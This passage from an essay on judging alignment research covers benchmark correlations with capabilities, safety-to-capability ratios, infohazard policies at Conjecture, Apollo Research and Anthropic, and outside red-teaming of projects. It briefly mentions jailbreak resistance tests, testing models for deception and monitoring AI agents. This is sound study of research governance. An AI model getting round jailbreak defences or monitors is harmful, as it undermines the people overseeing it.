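A long answer about a project's risks can still lack substance. On the balance between safety and capabilities, *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) begins by saying that efforts to improve capabilities should first consider safety in its social context. It concedes that people could direct capabilities towards bad ends "in a more comprehensive way", adds that hostile nations already seem to understand this, and concludes that the work helps safety more than it harms it. The answer gives no mechanism or measurement that a reader could check. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave even less in their sample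 sheet for a theoretical paper on why AI systems might seek power, writing "N/A" under ways the work could hasten capabilities or existential risk. They could at least have considered whether a proof that capable agents tend to gain power might attract people who want power.

The team with the question-asking assistant could give a good answer by saying that agents will probably finish more long tasks, because fewer will go wrong at the first misunderstanding, and that the team will run three coding benchmarks before and after training to measure the increase. Answering "our work concerns communication, not capabilities" would be evasive.

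### Do safety tests measure safety?

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves a safety score and how much it changes general capabilities. This only helps if the safety score measures something other than general capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, tests whether safety scores do. The title refers to presenting ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

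They put the results of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, and used each model's position along it as its capabilities score. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in the table, so it is a reasonable summary of general ability.

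Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on safety benchmarks and calculated the Spearman correlation between each set of results and the capabilities scores. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

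| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard science questions, used to study oversight of stronger AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
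| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get round restrictions) | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Ethical behaviour in adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with capabilities, and that a benchmark's name was a poor guide to whether it did. ETHICS, a test of human values that Hendrycks helped create, correlated with capabilities more strongly than either test of preferences. Hendrycks and Mazeika had suggested in 2022 that researchers could limit side effects on capabilities by modelling lasting human values instead of users' preferences about tasks. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers have to measure the correlation because they cannot work it out by argument.

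They also called alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research, which goes well beyond their data. They listed plausible arguments for and against each area and showed that the correlations varied, but they did not test how well theorists could predict them. A correlation also cannot show whether a theoretical idea will eventually prevent an accident.

### A toy example

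The calculation is easy to follow with five invented models. Rank 1 is the least capable or least safe, and rank 5 the most.

| Model | Capability | Safety test A | Safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 1 |

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

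where n is the number of models. On test A only S and T differ from their capability ranks, by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2. The correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On test B the squared differences are 9, 9, 1, 1 and 16, which make 36, so the correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. Test A looks like a capability test under another name, while on test B the more capable models mostly do worse.

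The correlation describes how existing models differ from each other, not what happens when a researcher changes one of them, so it does not show that research on test A advances capabilities. Suppose someone invents a training method that adds ten points to every model's score on test A and changes nothing else. The models keep the same order, so the correlation is still 0.9, even though the method improved safety without improving capabilities. The five models might line up on test A because the richest developers spend the most on both computing power and safety staff. A low correlation likewise does not rule out capability gains from a project. A method could improve both test B and mathematics in model R, whatever the pattern across the other models.

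A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that good Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across language models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20. However, researchers often use the Brier score to compare calibration methods on a single model, where it may isolate calibration quite well.

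A high correlation is still useful in an assessment, mainly for the third step. If models improve on a test as they become more capable, the problem may go away without the project, provided the test captures the problem. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about these findings, makes the same qualification and calls correlations a starting point for predicting which safety properties more capable systems will have. The size of the improvement matters as well as the order of the models' scores. If all five models scored between 70 and 74 on test A, greater capability would barely raise the score, and a safety method that added 20 points would stand out despite the correlation of 0.9.

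Ren and colleagues prefer safety tests that control for capabilities by design. Comparing one model before and after applying a safety method would also control for capabilities, but they doubt that researchers will stick to this, because anyone can raise a popular score more easily by using a stronger model. Early work on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capabilities, but later researchers drifted away from them. Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included that part as a comparison and its scores had a 0.77 correlation with capabilities.

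The models in their study date from 2024 or earlier, and later work suggests that the correlations are not stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined safety tests for AI agents and found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure across 21 models. Adding 19 newer models weakened the correlation to −0.16. Correlations among models from the same organisation varied in sign and averaged near zero. Models of similar capability also differed in safety between organisations. This fits the suspicion that the pattern across models partly reflects who made them.

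Choosing a safety test is also harder than choosing a capability test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks. Those described as measuring the same capability ranked models in much the same order, but those described as measuring the same aspect of safety did not. The paper does not attribute this to poor design, since a concept such as fairness or honesty may have several parts. A team planning a project should still name several safety tests in advance, because a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others.

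Negative correlations also need careful interpretation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it can help design a weapon. Similarly, the −0.88 for biological weapons in the table reflects knowledge, not a growing willingness to help, because the test gives a lower safety score to a model that knows more.

### Safety progress per unit of capabilities progress

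Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that safety researchers improve the "safety-capabilities ratio". Guest and colleagues give a version of this rule for governments and charities, which they say should favour the alignment work that most reduces large-scale risks relative to how much it makes AI more useful. The rule's advantages are that it stops researchers from taking credit for safety gains that any better model would bring, still allows work with some side effects, and directs public money to work that companies have less reason to fund.

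Taken literally, the ratio of safety to capabilities progress can favour trivial projects. A project that brings 1 unit of safety and 0.01 units of capabilities has a ratio of 100, while one that brings 50 units of safety and 5 of capabilities has a ratio of only 10, yet the second may be far more valuable. Guest and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the ratio to rank projects. A funder starts with the best ratios and moves on to worse ones as its budget grows. Even so, nobody has a common unit for the two kinds of progress.

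Steiner had a more basic objection. He thought a single ratio could summarise a decision but did not help him reason his way to one, and he drew his tech tree largely in reaction to pictures that reduce research to such a ratio. Two projects may have the same measured effect on capabilities today but open up very different possibilities. The induction-heads paper did not by itself make any model more capable, so any ratio calculated before H3 appeared would have looked excellent.

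One reader of Steiner's post defended a simpler picture in which research fills two fuel tanks, one for alignment and one for capabilities, and humanity loses if the capabilities tank fills first. This picture is useful as shorthand and for ruling out clearly bad projects. But estimating how much a finding will eventually add to each tank requires the forecast Steiner wanted. A team can keep the ratio for effects it can measure and write a separate forecast of what the result would make possible.

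Some researchers say they need to advance capabilities now to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of safety problems can be studied today, and that safety researchers can leave general capabilities to the many people working on them. Their answer is convincing when the capability will arrive soon anyway. It is weaker when a safety method depends on something nobody else is building, but in that case the team should be able to say what that is.

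The ratio also doesn't show that research impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme cases account for much of the total. Most findings change very little, but a few, such as the transformer design, change the whole field. An average ratio over past projects is therefore a poor guide to the next project, which may be one of those few.

This is also why, as Chan argued, a clean record is weak evidence. Suppose one paper in 200 does serious harm. A team that has published 20 papers would still have a 90% chance of having caused no serious harm. At a rate of one in 1,000, that chance would be 98%. A clean record therefore hardly helps to tell the two rates apart, although one is five times the other. It helps even less if the first 20 papers were minor and the next one is a major discovery.

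The harms and benefits of alignment research are both heavy-tailed, and a single breakthrough could bring both, so heavy tails are not simply a reason for caution. Some interpretability researchers believe that indirect effects on capabilities are so hard to trace that trying to do so mostly paralyses people, especially beginners. A reasonable compromise is to spend little time assessing a project that confirms a known result, and much more assessing one that could change how people design or train networks.

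### How assessments go wrong

The people who know a project best usually assess it, and they want it to go ahead. All five of Hendrycks and Mazeika's sample sheets favour the work. The two researchers chose the papers as examples of research that reduces risk, so this does not show that researchers always approve their own projects. But the samples give newcomers no example of a sheet that ends with "we should not do this". Outside reviewers can help, especially if they see the assessment before the money is spent.

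Grant applicants may be tempted to label capabilities work as safety research, which can bias a project's description before anyone assesses it. Ren and colleagues think companies have a similar incentive when the public or regulators press them to look responsible. People also tend to accept a paper as safety research because it comes from a safety team, although they might see the same paper by different authors as ordinary capabilities work. Ren and colleagues do not estimate how often any of this happens. A funder can reduce the problem by judging a proposal without its title and authors, and by asking what it would contribute if nobody called it safety research.

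Assessors also dismiss small effects one at a time. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged the faster GPT-2 software but left the box for general goals unticked, because the change was minor and other tools already offered similar speed. On their sheet for a paper about detecting unusual inputs, they acknowledged that the work might improve how models choose what to learn from, but again left the box unticked because there had been little crossover so far. On a third sheet, for a method that trains models to resist attacks, they noted that later researchers had used the general approach to improve language models, but called this a one-off improvement and said it was not part of the paper.

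Each excuse is reasonable by itself, and the point about other tools is the comparison that the third step requires. But a hundred projects that each speed up capabilities by 0.1% add up to about 10%, and no single assessment would reveal the total. If the effects follow a heavy-tailed distribution, most small effects really are small, but an assessor could have written "little crossover so far" about an important idea just before someone borrowed it. The team should therefore estimate the size of even a small effect instead of ticking a box, so that a funder or laboratory can add up the estimates across all its projects and check later which effects grew.

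## Writing the handling policy before the results exist

A team can estimate every risk of a project and still have no rule for what to do when one occurs. Suppose researchers are looking for the parts of a language model that determine which facts it keeps from a long document, so that they can detect when a model leaves out something it has read. Halfway through, they notice that they can delete half of what the model stores about a document without making its answers worse, which would make many chatbots cheaper to run.

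If the team has no handling policy when the result arrives, that is a bad time to write one. A doctoral student has drafted the paper and needs it to get a job. The laboratory's director thinks the discovery could become a product and would like to keep it from competitors for a year, and calling it an information hazard would make the delay easier to defend. Twelve colleagues heard about it at a group meeting last week, and one has already mentioned it to a friend at another company.

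Before the project started, none of these people knew what the team would find, so they couldn't have known which rule would suit them. The team could also have kept the result off the meeting's agenda until somebody had looked at it.

A policy also makes secrecy less awkward. Researchers who keep something from colleagues normally lose some goodwill, and Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) aims to prevent this entirely by making secrecy a routine that nobody has to justify.

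The drawback of writing the policy early is that the team doesn't yet know what it will find. It can't settle in advance what to do with each result, but it can settle who will decide, how soon and on what grounds. It can also allow for later changes to the policy, as long as it keeps the old version on file and doesn't apply the new one to results it already has.

### Registering a study and registering its handling

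Preregistration usually covers the study itself. Researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, so they can't try twenty analyses and report the one that worked. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) describes registering a plan to examine at least 30 randomly chosen alignment papers, with two people coding each one. So far he has coded ten by himself and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. Because the plan is public, readers can see how far this work falls short of it.

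A team can preregister a study without writing a policy for handling its results. The six researchers might have registered a perfect analysis plan and still not known what to do with a cheaper way to run chatbots.

Preregistration can conflict with a handling policy. Some journals accept a study based on its plan and agree to publish the results however they turn out. This helps counter the habit of publishing only successes, but it could commit a team to publishing something harmful. A team that registers its study should therefore state in the same document that its handling policy takes priority.

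### What the policy has to settle

| What to fix in advance | What can happen if the team leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Scope: which work and which harms the rules cover | People argue about whether a finding counts at all |
| Triggers: the events that force a decision | Nobody calls a meeting, because no single week's result looks alarming |
| Disclosure tiers: the permitted audiences | "Confidential" means something different to each person |
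| Default tier: where a result sits until somebody decides | The first person to mention it decides |
| Who decides | The most senior or most impatient person does |
| Who can overrule them | A self-interested decision stands |
| Time limits for decisions | Authors wait for months, then give up or talk |
| Review dates for restrictions | A restriction outlasts the danger |
| Penalties | A deliberate leak costs the leaker nothing |
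| Honest mistakes | People hide accidental leaks that colleagues could still have contained |

Triggers work best when two people looking at the same result would agree on whether it meets them. For example, "the same score with 10% less computing power" can be measured, whereas people may disagree about what counts as "significant capability gains". Measurable triggers will miss some hazards, so a policy also needs one that depends on judgement, such as a written concern from any member of the team.

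The policy should also specify what happens when a review date is missed. If the restriction lapses, a dangerous result can be released because someone forgot to renew it. If the restriction simply continues, the reviewer can put off the decision indefinitely. A better rule is to keep the restriction in place but pass the decision to someone else who has no reason to delay it.

### Conjecture's policy

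Conjecture published its internal rules in July 2022, partly so that outsiders could hold the company to them and partly to give other organisations something to improve on. It designed them to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to other policies.

Conjecture's rules cover only information that could speed up progress towards AGI. They exclude threats to the company's reputation, which makes it harder to use the policy to hide embarrassing news. But they also exclude misuse, so a cheaper way to train a chatbot to avoid political topics would not count as a hazard.

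The things Conjecture presumes hazardous include code, techniques and theories that help people train networks faster. They also include the news that the company uses such a technique, or is merely interested in one, even if the technique is already in the literature. Bostrom would call such news an attention hazard.

Conjecture has three disclosure tiers:

- Secret: only people on a written list may know about the project.
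- Private: members of named groups may know, for example the staff of Conjecture and of one other laboratory.
- Public: anyone may know.

The policy tells staff to use the private tier sparingly, because it isn't always clear who belongs to a group. Where possible, it applies a tier to a whole project or code repository, since people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. As a result, some harmless details of a secret project become secret too.

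Each secret or private project at Conjecture has an access document that lists the people or groups who know about the project and any facts they may share more widely. For a secret project, everyone who knows the secret must agree to each exception in writing. Conjecture admits that the document is a minor security risk, but without it nobody would know whom to ask after a leak.

At Conjecture, the coordinator is Connor Leahy, the chief executive, who has access to every secret and private project. When a project starts, he and the project lead discuss what information it covers, what already exists in writing, who knows and who should know, and then choose a tier. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and he must agree unless he can show that the matter is more complicated.

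Conjecture wants any new project that could "conceivably" advance capabilities to start as secret. Taken literally, this would cover nearly all alignment research. Its notes for staff are more relaxed and allow them to freely discuss an idea that would help alignment and has only a very small chance of boosting capabilities. The notes give no figure for "very small", so two careful employees could treat the same idea differently.

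Moving a project from one tier to another requires different people to agree:

| Change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every member of the project and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public to private | Conjecture advises against trying |
| Public or private to secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project lead |

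When a private project becomes secret, the team tells everyone who already has access, asks them to read the policy and adds them to the list. Conjecture warns staff to do this without attracting attention.

Sharing a secret with one more person is easier than changing its tier. A member proposes the newcomer to the project lead, and the other members can object. The coordinator settles any disagreement and can veto a newcomer even if the whole team approves.

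These rules make it much easier to restrict a project than to release it, since one cautious member can block publication. If each of eight members independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to publish, all eight would agree only 43% of the time. The rules may be sensible when a leak could be catastrophic, but they would also keep many useful results hidden.

Under Conjecture's policy, outsiders have a say only when the team wants to publish. They cannot challenge a decision to keep something secret, and the chief executive, who also has a business to run, has the most influence over that decision. Conjecture suggested four possible outside advisers, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but had not confirmed any of them when it published the policy.

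Anyone who leaks deliberately, including a senior leader, loses their job immediately. The coordinator judges whether a leak was deliberate and has to be open about the process with everyone who shares the secret. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next person in line takes over. Conjecture promises leniency for mistakes, especially in the policy's first months, so that people report them quickly. An employee who leaks by accident still has to trust the coordinator to see it as an accident.

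The whole company reviews the policy every three months, and project leads can update their access documents then. Conjecture sets no deadline for anyone to justify keeping a secret. It also tells staff to share sensitive information aloud rather than in writing when possible, partly because online documents keep their editing history. This makes leaks less likely but leaves an auditor with little to check.

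Secrecy is also hard on people. Conjecture's staff were mostly young immigrants who socialised largely with colleagues and talked about work. Conjecture treats the strain as a security problem as well as a personal one, since a lonely or stressed employee is more likely to reveal secrets. It considers giving people some non-secret work, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project, but guarantees neither.

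The policy was still on the company's website in August 2026. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a shorter version, lists the coordinator's successors by job title instead of by name and omits the suggested advisers. Neither document is evidence that staff still follow the rules. Employees sign nondisclosure agreements that repeat the policy, but critics have pointed out that the company's leaders can apparently change the policy whenever they like.

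### How many people can keep a secret?

Conjecture bases its case for small circles on a short calculation. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, and they act independently, the probability that all of them keep it is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Conjecture gives the results for 30 people, and the same formula gives the other columns:

| Chance that each person keeps it | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
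|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Conjecture concludes that secrets will leak if everyone in the company knows them. This is fair for the lower two rows, but if each person is 99% reliable, a company of 30 would probably keep the secret. The conclusion depends heavily on how reliable each person is, which Conjecture assumed and did not measure.

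The risk of a leak also grows with time. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret for one year, the chance that 30 people all keep it for three years is about 1%.

Assuming independence probably makes the results too pessimistic. If most of the danger comes from one shared cause, such as a badly protected folder, people's failures will tend to coincide, and the chance that nobody fails is higher than the formula gives. Many leaks also do little damage because the listener can't use the information. Conjecture still wants to prevent those leaks, since each new person can pass the secret on.

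The calculation is most useful for deciding how many people to put on an access list. A team that wants a 90% chance of keeping a secret can tell about ten people if each is 99% reliable, but only two if each is 95% reliable.

### Apollo Research and Anthropic

Apollo Research (2023), an organisation that tests advanced models for deception, uses the same three names for its tiers, but its private tier includes all employees and sometimes chosen outsiders, so information in that tier becomes more likely to leak as the organisation grows. Every new project starts as secret, even if no one sees a hazard in it, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so.

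The director normally chooses the tier after talking to the people who proposed the project and, optionally, to someone from the security team. Apollo Research reassesses a project at every stage and prefers to widen access in small steps. It also promises to actively try to publish whatever it considers safe, since publication speeds up research and lets others criticize the work. The published policy is much shorter than Conjecture's and has no procedure for appeals, penalties or mistakes, and no review dates for individual projects.

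The default was still in force in late 2025, when Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) repeated that new projects start at the highest level of secrecy. Two months later the organisation became a for-profit public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it had taken money from investors and was building products to monitor AI agents. It reserved two seats on its future board for independent directors who may put its mission first.

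The announcement did not change the publishing rules, but the new structure gives Apollo an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy that it did not have before, since it now sells monitoring tools and may want to hide how they work. If every project starts as secret, outsiders can't tell whether a project stays secret because it is dangerous or only because it is commercially valuable. Any company with this default could reduce the problem by recording whether each restriction protects the public or the business.

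Anthropic has described its procedure only in outline. A forum user asked whether holding back capabilities research while generally publishing the rest was too simple a policy, given that RLHF and interpretability had both helped capabilities. Anthropic replied that it considers no research area automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. It thought that discussing in detail what it regards as safe to publish would be irresponsible.

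Judging each release separately avoids clearing a paper because of its field. But outsiders don't know who reviews papers at Anthropic, what standard the reviewers apply, or how often they have stopped a paper. Outsiders also can't tell whether the procedure still works as the company described it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has a section on publication and redactions, but that section is part of the rules for the company's risk reports.

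Another forum user at first suspected that a company hiding its policy must have a bad one, then largely dropped the suspicion. Companies get little credit for publishing good policies, and critics may misread them. The user suggested a company could instead show its policy to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion of it.

### A public record of restrictions

Navaie wants outsiders to be able to see that a restriction exists, who approved it and when it comes up for review. He proposes this as part of a code of conduct for alignment research, which has four levels of disclosure:

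| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation procedure, overall results and a summary of the main uncertainties |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without the prompts, weights or attack details that could help someone build or misuse a system, plus a logged reason |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, for approved outsiders who agree to conditions |
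| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

L2 limits who sees the material and L3 limits when, and a team might want to do both, so the levels do not form a single scale from open to closed. At every level the public learns that the material exists, whereas at Conjecture people with no need to know should not even learn how many secret projects there are.

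Navaie bases the amount of preregistration on what a claim is for. He asks little of exploratory work beyond labelling speculation, listing uncertainties and declaring conflicts of interest. Researchers who want an experiment to guide the field should register it or at least write an analysis plan. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk also need an independent test, and claims used to justify releasing a system must meet the whole code, including registering hypotheses. These requirements concern the study, and Navaie does not ask researchers to decide beforehand how they would handle a dangerous result.

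His procedure for restrictions therefore begins once somebody wants one. A committee meets with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no ties to the study, and an outside expert. For claims that could justify releasing a system, Navaie wants a standing body with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical research on people. The committee completes and signs a form with five parts:

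1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible this is, and how much harm to expect.
3. Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger.
4. Which level of disclosure applies.
5. The date or condition for looking at the decision again.

The committee then makes an entry in a public log, listing the level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed, but none of the material itself. Navaie is inconsistent about whether the log should also give the reason for withholding. An entry that reads "Withheld: training code" reveals very little, but adding "because it halves the compute needed for long documents" would give away most of the finding.

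Anyone can challenge a restriction because it is too broad, has continued past its review date, or was imposed by a committee that was not independent enough. A new committee then reviews it, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

Navaie's burden of proof is the reverse of Apollo's. He counts any part of the form that the committee leaves blank as a reason to refuse the restriction, whereas at Apollo a finding stays secret if nobody argues for releasing it. Navaie's rule protects better against a director who wants to hide a product, while Apollo's is safer when a hazard is real but hard to describe. Navaie sets no deadline for the committee and no rule for what happens to the material while it deliberates, so a team that used his form would have to add both.

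Nobody has yet tested whether such committees decide well. Navaie scored eight well-known alignment papers against the code, and a second person scored three of them. The two agreed on 83% of the scores for those three, which suggests that people can apply the scheme consistently. He calls the code a proposal, not a proven intervention. He also expects that a laboratory adopting it alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid, so he wants conferences, funders and regulators to require it of everyone.

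### What a registry can give away

A public register of research plans could point people to dangerous topics. Aaron Scher raises this problem in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, which considers a register linked to a journal that would publish failed experiments as well as successful ones. Listing hazardous projects would let everyone see them, but omitting them might leave obvious gaps in the map of current research, which a novice could use to find the dangerous directions. A team that registered a project and then published nothing might also reveal too much.

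Scher doubts the argument about gaps, because it would count against any clear overview of the field. A gap also has many innocent explanations. Perhaps nobody has had the idea, or nobody would fund it.

Failure to publish after registration is more revealing, and it becomes more so as the register improves. Suppose that out of 100 registered projects, two go unpublished because their results are dangerous and 30 go unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as dull results or staff leaving. Only about 6% of the unpublished projects then have dangerous results. If the register gets people to publish dull results, the 30 might fall to three. Two of the five unpublished projects would then have dangerous results, and anyone who wanted to know what those results were about could read the registered plans.

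This problem applies mainly to plans for specific projects. Conjecture and Apollo published their handling rules without naming any project, so the tiers reveal nothing about their research. A laboratory can also require a handling policy for every project, however harmless, so that having one reveals nothing about the project's risk.

Project-specific triggers are harder to publish safely. Publishing "We will restrict any method that deletes stored text" would show competitors what kind of method to look for. A trusted organisation could instead keep a private registry, where it receives the plan, records the date and shows it only to approved auditors. But the registry would collect the field's most sensitive plans in one place, where a thief could take them all, and its staff would add to the number of people with access to each plan. Publishing each entry after a delay of, say, two years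 would avoid keeping it secret permanently, but this works well only if the danger fades with time.

Scher concluded that his register was probably not a good idea, mostly for practical reasons. Good reviewers may have better things to do, researchers may not take part, and writing up failures takes effort. He preferred simpler measures, such as small grants for publishing negative results. These objections apply less to a handling policy, which takes a page to write and needs no reviewers or journal.

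### Proving a date without showing the text

A team can prove it wrote its policy before a certain date, without letting anyone read it, by publishing a hash of the file. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Navaie recommends publishing hashes of released files so that people can detect later changes, and the same method works for a file nobody else has seen.

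SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a string of 64 characters, whether the file is one word or a whole book. A tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its SHA-256 hash, or to make two different files with the same hash. People can make such pairs for some older functions, including MD5, so a team should avoid those.

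The procedure has five steps:

1. The team finishes the policy and adds a long random string at the end.
2. It calculates the hash of the exact file.
3. It publishes the hash somewhere that records the date and that the team cannot edit later.
4. It stores the file safely.
5. When someone wants to check, the team hands over the file. The checker calculates the hash again and compares it with the published one.

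If they match, the file existed by the date of publication, and nobody has changed it since.

The random string protects short or predictable texts. Without it, if the file contained only the word "secret" or the word "public", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. A standard policy with a few blanks to fill in has the same weakness.

The method also helps researchers who want credit. A researcher who hashes a description of a discovery can prove years later that they already had it, even if someone else publishes first. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and gave the solution two years later.

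A hash does not prove that the policy is good or that the team followed it. It also does not prove who wrote the policy, since anyone can publish the hash of a file they were given. The team can refuse to show the file, and if they lose it or change even a single space, the hash is useless.

A team could also cheat by writing one policy that requires publication and another that forbids it, publishing their hashes in different places, and later revealing only the policy that suits it. To prevent this, an outside body can accept only one hash per project and require the team to reveal the matching policy by a fixed date. A hash can be checked only against the whole file, so a team that may want to reveal one clause without the others should hash each clause separately, with its own random string.

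Finally, the hash is visible, so a laboratory should publish one for every project. If it publishes one only when it starts something risky, competitors will notice.

### A model policy

The six researchers studying long documents could have adopted this policy before their first experiment. The figures are illustrative, and another team would choose its own.

1. Scope: These rules cover any result, code or idea from the project that could speed up capabilities or help someone misuse a model. They do not cover bad publicity. If the laboratory wants to protect a trade secret, it has to label it as one.
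2. Triggers: The panel meets if a result gives the same scores with at least 10% less computing power or memory, or adds two points on any of the three capability tests in the appendix. It also meets if a result makes it cheaper to remove a model's refusals or suppress a topic, or if any member raises a concern in writing.
3. Tiers: "Named" means people on the access list. "Vetted" means safety researchers at listed organisations who have accepted these rules. "Public" means everyone.
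4. Default: Every result starts as named. If it meets no trigger within 30 days, the authors may publish it.
5. Decision: The panel consists of the project lead, a safety researcher from another team and an outside expert. It meets within 14 days of a trigger, chooses a tier by majority vote, and records the threat, the likely harm, the possible safeguards and its reasons.
6. Overruling: Any member can appeal to an outside arbiter, whom the team chooses before work begins. The director can restrict a result further for 30 days, and only the arbiter can extend this.
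7. Time limits: A restriction lasts six months, and the panel needs fresh reasons to renew it. If the panel misses the date, the restriction stays in place and the arbiter decides within 14 days.
8. Review: The lead checks the access list every month, and the team reviews these rules every three months. Changes apply only to later results, and the team keeps every old version.
9. Mistakes: Anyone who leaks something by accident tells the lead within 24 hours. Nobody faces a penalty for an accident they report on time.
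10. Penalties: Anyone who leaks deliberately leaves the project and faces the laboratory's disciplinary process. The arbiter judges whether a leak was deliberate.
11. Credit: The laboratory keeps a dated record of who discovered what, and counts restricted work in references and promotions.
12. Registration: The laboratory publishes the general rules, without the triggers or the appendix. It also publishes a hash of the full text and shows the text to the arbiter. It opens the text after two years unless the arbiter objects.

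Under these rules, the finding that a model doesn't need half of what it stores would have met the 10% trigger on the day the team measured it. The six researchers would have kept it out of the group meeting, and the panel would have had two weeks to decide who else should see it. The student could have shown an employer a dated record of the work, and the director would have had to call the product a trade secret.

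## Having outsiders attack the project and the policy

A team has trouble finding the gaps in its own handling policy because its members already know what they meant by each clause. External red-teamers read the policy without that knowledge and try to make it fail.

Outsiders can attack a model by trying to make it do something dangerous, such as helping a criminal. They can attack a research project by looking for mistakes in its claim to reduce risk, as Guest and colleagues propose, and a policy by inventing events that its rules would handle badly. Most published practice is about attacking models. Reviewers of projects and policies can use much of the same method, but good test results for a model don't show that the project or policy is sound. For example, a chatbot could pass every safety test even though censors could easily reuse its training method.

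### How to run a review

Suppose the team that wants AI assistants to ask about ambiguous instructions has finished its risk assessment. The team claims the work will prevent accidents and do little to advance capabilities, and it wants outsiders to test that claim.

The team first chooses reviewers who have relevant skills and no stake in the answer. An engineer who builds commercial agents would know how quickly a company could use the method, but might also take the idea back to their employer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with outside testers, who often have research or business interests and can gain an unfair advantage from early access to a model. The team also needs more than one reviewer, since experts can disagree. Guest and colleagues' reviewers sometimes disputed their examples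 of alignment work that mainly reduces risk.

Next, the team writes specific questions for the reviewers, such as "How could a company use this method to make agents work unsupervised for longer, and how many months would it save?" A question like "Is this project safe?" is too broad. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with a hypothesis about the risk, who would cause it and who would suffer. Reviewers should still have some time to follow their own ideas, since the team may have overlooked the main danger.

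The two sides then settle access, confidentiality and pay. Reviewers can't judge a project's side effects from an abstract, so they need the full proposal, the risk assessment and any pilot results. Each reviewer could also leak a finding, so belongs on the access list. A fixed fee that doesn't depend on the verdict is best, preferably paid by the funder. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small organisations that can easily come to depend on the AI companies they assess.

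The team and the reviewers should also agree at the start on what the reviewers may publish. If the team waits until it has seen an unfavorable report, it will want a veto. A fair agreement might give the team two weeks to correct factual errors and let it remove only certain kinds of detail, such as working code. The reviewers could then publish their verdict, and say so if they thought the team had removed too much.

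During the review, the reviewers should work separately before they compare notes. This stops the most confident one from steering the rest, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of what they all missed. If one reviewer finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *c* flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is

a × b ÷ c

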